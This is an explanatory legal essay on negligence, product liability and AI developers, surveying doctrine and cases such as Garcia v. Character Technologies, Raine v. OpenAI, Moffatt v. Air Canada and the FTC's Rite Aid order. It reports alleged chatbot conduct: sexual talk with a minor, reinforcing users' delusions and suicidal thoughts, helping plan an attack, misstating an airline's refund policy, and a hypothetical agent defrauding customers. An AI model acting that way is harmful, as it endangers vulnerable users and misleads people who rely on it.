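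Custom is still useful evidence, because a precaution that competitors already take is plainly practical. A developer that omits a test its rivals all run will struggle to explain why. The absence of a test across the industry is weaker evidence that omitting it was reasonable. For example, OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Even if no other developer had such a test, a court could ask whether OpenAI could have built one at reasonable cost.

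Courts can also change what is customary. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) gives the example of X-rays, which many doctors regarded as a toy after their first medical use in 1895. Within about two years, American judges began to accept X-ray pictures as evidence in malpractice suits. Surgeons were soon advised to X-ray every difficult case, if only to protect themselves in court.

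Choi suggests that AI developers might fit better under the rule for doctors and lawyers. Courts usually judge them by the established customs of their field, and where the field has several schools of thought, a practitioner may follow any of them. He argues that AI practice changes too quickly and varies too much for one standard of reasonableness. Experts would still have to explain their customs in court, and a court could punish obviously unacceptable practices.

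The drawback is that the industry would largely write its own standard. Medicine has had centuries to develop its customs, and medical schools and licensing boards enforce them. A handful of competing companies set the customs of advanced AI, and all of them are under pressure to launch first. Hurwitz and Lu ask what "industry practice" means in such a young industry. If each company gives its testers a week, a week becomes the custom, and the rule in *The T. J. Hooper* is meant to prevent such a custom from deciding whether a company was careless.

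### Laws, standards and company rules

Breaking a safety law is stronger evidence of carelessness than departing from custom. If the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that happened, many courts treat the violation as carelessness in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. Obeying the law helps a defendant less, because courts normally treat compliance as the minimum unless legislators have decided otherwise. Michigan, for example, has shielded the makers of federally approved drugs from most suits over them. Presidential orders on AI rarely help a claimant, because they direct government agencies and usually state that they give private citizens no right to sue.

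Voluntary standards set out what an industry or expert body considers good practice. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported court decisions on technology, from ladders to power lines, and found that following a standard almost never wins a negligence case and ignoring one is rarely enough to lose it. Judges ask whether the standard applied to this defendant and this danger, and what the lawyer is using it to prove. A Mississippi court refused to treat an engineering standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry knew in 1974, but a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible.

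Their survey deserves some caution because the sample is small. They also disclose that ChatGPT helped them research and draft the article, and one footnote combines the names of two unrelated cases. But the main finding is probably right, because it agrees with *The T. J. Hooper* and with what van der Merwe and colleagues say about regulations.

Another weakness of AI standards is that governments and companies are writing them before they have much experience of what goes wrong, whereas most safety standards grew out of years of accidents. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to matter first as material for expert witnesses, who need a recognisable benchmark for judging a company. A developer could show that it followed a respected risk-management process. If the claimant replied that the process never covered what a companion app might say to a suicidal teenager, a jury would have good reason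 to give that process less weight.

A company's own safety rules can damage its defence more than anyone else's. Courts admit internal policies as evidence, and if a company increases the danger by breaking its own rule, the claimant can argue that it knew about the risk, had worked out a precaution and evidently considered that precaution affordable. This covers much of Hand's formula. For example, a claimant would hardly need an expert to explain the problem if a developer's published policy promised six weeks of testing and the developer allowed only one.

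However, a company that breaks its own policy is not automatically liable, because the policy may be stricter than reasonable care requires. Some claimants argue that adopting a policy creates a legal duty to follow it, but courts usually require proof that somebody relied on the promise or that it made the danger worse. A federal court in Kansas rejected such a claim against the seed company Syngenta in a case about purely financial losses.

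### Companies that write things down

A company's own test results can become evidence against it, so lawsuits may discourage testing, as Ramakrishnan concedes. He compares AI developers with makers of toxic chemicals, who have often found it safer not to investigate their own products. Chemical makers at least face regulators who can demand tests, whereas in 2026 he described regulation of AI before release as "anemic".

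The usual reply is that failing to test is also careless. A company that did not test has no results to show a jury, and it cannot plead ignorance of a danger that a careful developer would have found. Good test records can also help a company defend itself, and OpenAI relied on its pre-release testing in its answer to the suit by Adam Raine's parents. Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that careful testing will protect the company in court, which they could not say if it had to pay whether or not it was careful. US courts also generally bar claimants from using a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, so companies can fix a fault without the repair being treated as an admission.

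This reply works well for familiar dangers but is less convincing for dangers that nobody has studied yet, because no outsider will notice that a test is missing. The records are most damaging to a company that finds a danger and launches anyway, since a company that fixes the danger can cite them in its defense. The law therefore mainly discourages companies from investigating problems they don't intend to fix. Unfortunately, those include problems that would delay a launch by months.

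Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could add extra damages when a company failed to discover and disclose the harm it caused, or failed to hire independent investigators. Legislators could also make directors and officers pay personally after a catastrophe if the company had not used such investigators. He doubts this would be enough, so he also wants regulation that has independent parties check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

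### Gaps in the law of negligence

The limits on the duty of care apply to financial loss as well as emotional harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that talks sexually to a child and causes severe distress. Ramakrishnan argues that under existing doctrine neither victim could normally recover from the developer in negligence, because the developer owed them no duty of care. He compares the sales agent to a stock trader's parrot that escapes and starts giving what sound like share tips. The trader owes no duty of care to people who lose money by following the tips, and the law does not yet treat the developer differently.

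Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. He keeps the duty narrow because a general duty to avoid causing distress might let users sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown fond of, and some users did grieve when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. In a case that offers some precedent, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster, because the bank knew or should have known what he was likely to do. But applying that reasoning to software would be new law, and some judges will prefer to leave it to legislators.

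His second reform, letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone, would apply if a chatbot urged a user to commit suicide. Courts already allow this inference for some accidents, under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. The drawback of either version is that claimants who can win without internal documents have less reason to seek them, and lawsuits are one of the few ways the public gets to see such documents. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make injured people investigate for everyone else's benefit. Injured people would also still have reason to investigate, since evidence of a rushed launch can increase the damages.

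### Would the tests have prevented the harm?

A claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose that six more weeks of testing would catch only 40% of defects in the earlier product, which had a 4% chance of a defect. The testing would cost $30 million and prevent an expected $32 million of harm, so skipping it is still careless. But an injured user has to show that the testing would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and testing that misses 60% of defects probably would not have. On a strict application of this rule, the company would owe the user nothing, despite its carelessness.

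Evidence that managers ignored an earlier warning helps a claimant prove that the launch was careless. But the same evidence makes it harder to argue that one more test would have stopped the launch, because the company might have ignored that result too.

Weil sees causation as another reason to abandon the negligence standard for advanced AI, because nobody can trace an injury through a model's inner workings to a missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the causation requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Under this reasoning, many claimants in the 40% example could prove causation. But not every court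 goes that far, and a claimant cannot know in advance how lenient the judge will be.

A court can judge whether a developer was careless without understanding how its AI model works, just as it judges drivers without understanding their neurons. It can look at the developer's policies, accident rates and decisions about release. Finding out which model was involved is harder. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log what users do with it. If it publishes the model for download, there may be no logs, so this riskier form of release can also be harder to sue over.

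### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer worth $5 billion whose product might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The table uses his figures for cost and risk. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming the company must pay for any catastrophe until its money runs out.

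| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Company's expected loss | Company's total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

By Hand's formula, the company should choose the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents $800 million more in expected harm. But the basic programme is cheapest for the company, because bankruptcy caps its losses at $5 billion however bad the catastrophe is.

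Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company a better incentive than strict liability, because being careful might let it avoid paying. His figures only partly support this. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, choosing that programme lowers the company's total cost to $50 million, so it has reason to do so. If the court insists on the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it does better to keep the basic programme and risk being held liable. The larger the possible disaster, the less the threat of a lawsuit can do to prevent it. A company that has already caused one disaster may even take greater risks, since only a huge success could save it.

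Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk. Suppose a launch carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million. It also carries a one-in-100 chance of a minor accident of the same kind. If a court charges the company $10 billion whenever the minor accident happens, the company's expected payment is also $100 million, equal to the expected harm.

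The idea is clever but hard to put into practice. Somebody would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and some disasters may come without warning. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the minor accident did $50 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 200 times that. Weil's plan would probably need legislation, and perhaps a change in the Supreme Court's position.

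### Liability without carelessness

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the worked example with a 2% chance of a defect, skipping the extra tests is reasonable, so under a negligence rule the people injured would bear their own losses. Under the directive, the company would generally have to compensate them.

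The directive also makes proof easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company may rebut that presumption. Much of this resembles what Ramakrishnan wants American courts to do in negligence cases.

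Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property and data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots, but pure financial loss does not count. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove that defence. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive. Each country must also write the new rules into its own law, so claimants may have to wait if their parliament is late. The European Commission has abandoned a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made carelessness easier to prove.

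In the United States, strict product liability depends on whether an AI system counts as a product. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that no state court had clearly settled the question for software, although a federal judge let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. He also warns that product liability would not cover harms from models that a company uses only internally or fails to protect from theft. Choi writes that American courts have moved back towards asking whether the maker of a product behaved reasonably. He doubts that developers learn much from strict liability if they don't yet know how to prevent the harm, but he accepts that it is the right policy for people who think AI is not ready for public release.

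Congress has proposals both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish enough about how the tools work. Ramakrishnan still listed the AI LEAD Act as a proposal in 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

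The American Law Institute's draft principles on AI liability may reach judges before a federal law does. The principles will not bind any court, but American judges often follow the institute's work when they have little precedent of their own.

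## What have lawsuits by injured people established?

Courts have a few AI cases to draw on while they wait for the American Law Institute, but in most of those cases the court never reached whether a company had been careless. A complaint contains only allegations. If the company asks a judge to dismiss it, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the law would then allow the claimant to win. At trial, a jury hears evidence from both sides and decides what happened. Many suits settle before then, which usually leaves the question of fault open.

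| Case | Main claims | Stage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Defective design, failure to warn | Jury verdict, August 2025 | Tesla 33% at fault and liable for about $243 million |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Negligence | Jury verdict, March 2026 | Meta and YouTube negligent |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Negligence, product liability, deception | Judge's ruling on dismissal, May 2025 | Most claims went ahead, then the parties settled |
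| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Negligence, product liability | Allegations, coordinated with 11 other cases in February 2026 | No finding about OpenAI's conduct |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Negligent misrepresentation | Tribunal decision, February 2024 | Air Canada liable for about C$812 |
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Breach of contract, bad faith | Judge's ruling on dismissal, February 2025 | Two contract claims went ahead |

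### Tesla and the distracted driver

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash similar to the one in Tempe, but this time the company faced a jury. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction without stopping and hit an SUV parked on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

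McGee settled separately, and Tesla went to trial in federal court in Miami. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the system's speed control with his foot on the accelerator. It said no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

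The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million for its share. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Companies that warn users to pay attention have an obvious defence in user misuse. In this case it reduced Tesla's share of the compensation by two thirds, but did not excuse the company. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can say which of the claimants' arguments persuaded them, but the verdict fits the NTSB's view of the Tempe crash, that a developer who depends on a human backup has to plan for the human's lapses.

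The verdict against Tesla rested on strict product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, not on negligence. But Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury evidently thought Tesla's conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

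### Negligence without a product

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features. Snapchat and TikTok had settled before the trial. The case was about social media, but people suing over chatbots make similar complaints about addictive products.

The claimant had also sued under strict product liability. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, those claims never reached the jury because the court held that social media platforms are intangible services, not products. California's two tests for defective design are whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. The court thought neither test would work because everyone uses social media differently.

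Negligence was different because it concerns how a company behaved, whether it makes hammers or runs a website. The court considered negligence flexible enough for a new technology, so the jurors could decide whether Meta and YouTube had taken reasonable care without deciding what kind of thing a platform is. The disadvantage for the claimant was that she had to prove carelessness.

Other courts have classified platforms differently. In the parallel federal litigation, a judge declined to call whole platforms products but held that particular features could be. In *Neville v. Snap*, a California case about minors who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, the court called product versus service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. Courts are also divided over whether the Uber app is a product. SCOCAblog argues that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling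 are products because a company builds them once and gives them to everyone. That argument is persuasive for features that work identically on every phone, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose most dangerous feature may be what it writes to one person.

Social media companies can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Claimants have got around this by suing over features the companies designed rather than over other users' posts. A jury's verdict binds only the parties to the case, so the thousands of similar claimants in California still have to prove their own injuries.

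### The first chatbot ruling

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent ten months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters, and had grown attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. At that stage, Judge Anne Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true.

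One of those allegations concerns early release. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a conversational model, LaMDA. According to Garcia, they tried to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. The two men left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched their own chatbot app about a year later. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired both.

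Character Technologies argued that it owed Sewell no duty of care. People generally have no legal duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does of a patient. Conway found no authority for extending that exception to a company that controls only an app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who can control that risk. She held that, on the facts alleged, the defendants had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public. This part of the ruling is probably the most useful to other claimants, because the duty arises from the decision to release the product and doesn't require a special relationship with the user.

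Conway held that Character.AI was a product under product liability law so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app's design rather than from what its characters said. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but a Florida court had held that the Lyft app was a product when a pedestrian claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but she also alleged design defects. She said the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

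Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, calls this distinction nonsensical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses. He is right about the stuttering, which consists of words on a screen. But a court can decide, without reading any of the messages, whether an app should have checked a child's age. Goldman answers that the Constitution forbids the government from requiring age checks online, so their absence cannot be a defect. That argument weakened a month after the ruling, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages.

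### Are a chatbot's words free speech?

The companies' broadest defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which courts have used to reject suits blaming films, songs and video games for violence or suicide. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

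Judge Conway wanted the companies to explain why words assembled by a language model express anything. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and it protects a website's choice of posts because the selection is expressive. In an earlier case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had wondered whether that protection still applies when a company leaves the choice to an AI system, since no human may have decided what to say. Conway thought Character.AI was closer to the situation Barrett described.

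Goldman replies that words strung together are by definition speech, and that the real question is who is speaking. This is the better objection, because readers can find ideas in a text without knowing whether a person wrote it. He also points out that one justice's comment in a separate opinion is not law. But calling the output speech would not have ended the case. Garcia's complaint about missing age checks, for instance, would survive even if every message were fully protected, unless courts also treated the decision not to check ages as protected expression.

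Conway also allowed claims against Google. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and specialised computing services that Character.AI could not have existed without, and that Google's own research had revealed the dangers. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a component and for knowingly assisting the app's release. Goldman notes that Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problems after 2021, which would undermine the claim that Google knew it was helping to distribute a defective product. Conway could not consider such evidence on a motion to dismiss.

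Conway also accepted the failure-to-warn claim, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. The companies had argued that Garcia needed to show she had a history of monitoring his technology or reading warnings, but Conway knew of no such rule. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

In July 2025, Judge Conway refused to let the companies appeal early, the lawyer Rinkerman (2026) notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also agreed to settle their suits against the companies, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The settlement came before a jury had tested Garcia's allegations or an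 appeals court had reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but are not bound by it.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October, they allege that the company twice weakened its rules on self-harm.

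The parents say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with instructions to give users space to feel "heard and understood", never "change or quit the conversation", and not encourage self-harm. The parents call these instructions contradictory. They allege that in February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They say their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

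There is a respectable argument for changing the original rule, because a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, and a good crisis counsellor would not hang up. A court would therefore have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care to make the new approach safe, for example by testing long conversations with vulnerable users. Adam's use rose after February, which may suggest that the change had an effect, but the timing alone cannot show whether the change or his worsening condition caused the rise.

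The parents allege that Altman bypassed safety procedures to launch GPT-4o early, that employees overrode recommendations to delay, and that investors pressed for an early release. The complaint identifies these employees and investors only as "John Doe" because the parents do not yet know their names. Court-ordered disclosure might reveal who approved the launch, or that no single person did.

The amended complaint changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The parents now say that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent and removed protections to keep them talking. The formal claims are still negligence and strict product liability, neither of which requires intent. But proof of intent would strengthen a demand for punitive damages and could help with causation. Under *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California decision, someone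 who intentionally causes severe distress can be liable for a resulting suicide where a merely careless person would not be. However, intent is much harder to prove. An executive who believed that a warmer chatbot would help people, for example, may have been careless without meaning harm.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. In its answer, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that for several years before using it, he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts.

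An earlier illness does not rule out liability, since the chatbot may still have been a substantial cause of his death. But it makes the parents' case harder, because they need evidence that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working, but they may also show that the system repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation. Jurors would need to see the full record, including what ChatGPT wrote after each referral.

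OpenAI also pleaded misuse, because its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. This defence usually depends on whether the company could have foreseen the misuse. It is very easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore the terms and that some users will talk about suicide. OpenAI revealed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide each week, according to JURIST. That is only 0.15% of users, but far too many people for such conversations to be unforeseeable. OpenAI released the figure after Adam's death, so his parents would have to show what the company knew before it.

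### Twelve cases before one judge

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court combined *Raine* with 11 other California suits for joint handling as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and First County Bank, the claimant in another of the cases, opposed it. The order of February 3, 2026 paused all twelve suits until a judge was assigned. Coordination keeps courts from deciding the same questions repeatedly and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings, but a family whose case is well advanced may have to wait for the others.

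The claimants accuse OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or adequate warnings. Some are relatives of people who died, while others are users who survived. They say the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Limits on the duty of care for purely emotional harm may hinder the surviving users' claims. The families do not face those limits, but they still have to prove that the chatbot helped cause a death.

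Unlike *Garcia*, most of the claimants' cases involve adults. Only two of the eight suits in the original request involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Showing that a product lacked age checks will not help the family of a 48-year-old. These families have to show that a design was unreasonable for adults, who have a stronger claim than minors to decide for themselves which conversations to have.

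Four of the eight suits rely on negligence per se, accusing OpenAI of breaking California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This is difficult to establish because the ban covers only deliberate acts. A court would have to find that a company can commit the offence through a chatbot's replies, or infer intent from what its employees knew when they designed the product.

Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits on October 14, 2026, and expect them to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI separately on the same day. None of these filings adds a finding that OpenAI was careless, and the claimants make many of the same allegations because they share lawyers.

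### When a user hurts somebody else

Cases in which a user attacks another person are harder for claimants, because the company can blame the attacker. In one of the coordinated suits, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in 2025. Soelberg's estate has also sued OpenAI, in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that suit while the California cases continue, and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly" misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. He decided only where the dispute could be heard, and the two courts may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

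In another case that April, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. The woman who sued said she was in immediate danger from her former boyfriend and that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, and she sued the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. The judge also told OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, which may help show when the company knew. The order protects her while the case continues but doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless.

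Most of the remaining defences come up in the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and helped him plan the attack. She also alleges that ChatGPT could not pass dangerous conversations to a human, and that OpenAI played down known risks to reach the market quickly. Rinkerman explains that one of her claims is negligent entrustment, which normally applies to someone who hands a dangerous object to a person unfit to use it. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted the gunman's account.

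OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law does not usually require people to warn others about a stranger's crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI can argue that it is not a therapist, and that a duty to report users would require it to monitor private conversations and would sometimes send police to the homes of innocent people, such as novelists.

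That is a strong answer to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, but a weaker one to the claim that ChatGPT should not have helped, because a company with no duty to warn outsiders can still have a duty to design its product with care. A lot therefore depends on the chat logs. If the gunman asked only harmless-looking questions, perhaps no reasonable safeguard would have stopped him. If he described a plan, OpenAI would have to explain why its systems missed it or did nothing.

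Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In her complaint, she also tries to pre-empt a defence under Section 230. That immunity covers information provided by somebody else, which describes a Facebook post much better than a ChatGPT answer. OpenAI could argue that its model responds to users' prompts and learned from other people's writing, but a human author does both too, and nobody would call an author's book information provided by somebody else. Section 230 is a better defence when a chatbot merely quotes a web page.

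### Companies that use AI on customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that a deployer cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused his refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

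The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that what it told him was accurate. The chatbot was part of the website, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had not shown why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

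Moffatt lost only money, which is normally hard to recover in negligence. He succeeded because negligent misrepresentation is an established exception, which covers people who reasonably rely on information from someone who owes them a duty of care. The tribunal did not explore how much testing a careful airline would have done, because Air Canada gave it no evidence about the chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, since an airline would also be responsible for an incorrect leaflet.

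In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients and families accuse the largest US health insurer of using a program called nH Predict to cut off care for elderly people. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, 91, was in a nursing home recovering from a broken leg and ankle when UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days. His family then paid for his care until he died about a year later.

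The claimants say that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that UnitedHealth kept using nH Predict because few people appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says the program helps staff plan care and that decisions follow Medicare's rules and the plan's terms. The reversal figure is alarming if correct, but it does not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

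In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. This defence concerns which law applies, so it can protect an insurer even if it used a program carelessly. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the judge could consider whether it had kept that promise without deciding how Medicare should work. He also excused the claimants from completing Medicare's long appeals process before suing. To win, they still have to show that the program, and not a clinician's judgement, determined when their care ended.

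## What can governments do when they think a launch was reckless?

A government can sue over a reckless launch without waiting for an injured person to sue. It can also ask the court to change how the company works, not just make it pay. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, took action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition software to look for shoplifters. The complaint and the order that settled it list examples of careless deployment.

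### Rite Aid's cameras

Rite Aid used facial recognition software in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. It compared shoppers' faces with a database of tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and alerted staff when it found a match. The FTC alleged that thousands of these alerts were false. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, and in one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, the software sent more than 900 alerts for one photograph, in more than 130 stores from New York to California.

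According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test its facial recognition software's accuracy before using it or ask whether anyone else had, even though the supplier's contract did not guarantee accuracy. Many photographs in the database were poor images from security cameras and employees' phones. Staff received little training about false matches, and the company did not track how often they happened. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods. In one week, the software reported the same suspect at 130 stores, an error that a quick check of the alerts should have caught.

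Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped the pilot more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms it had built from them. Before using a similar system, it would have to assess the risks in writing, test the system's accuracy and train its staff. It would then have to monitor errors and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The chief executive had to certify each year that the company was obeying the order.

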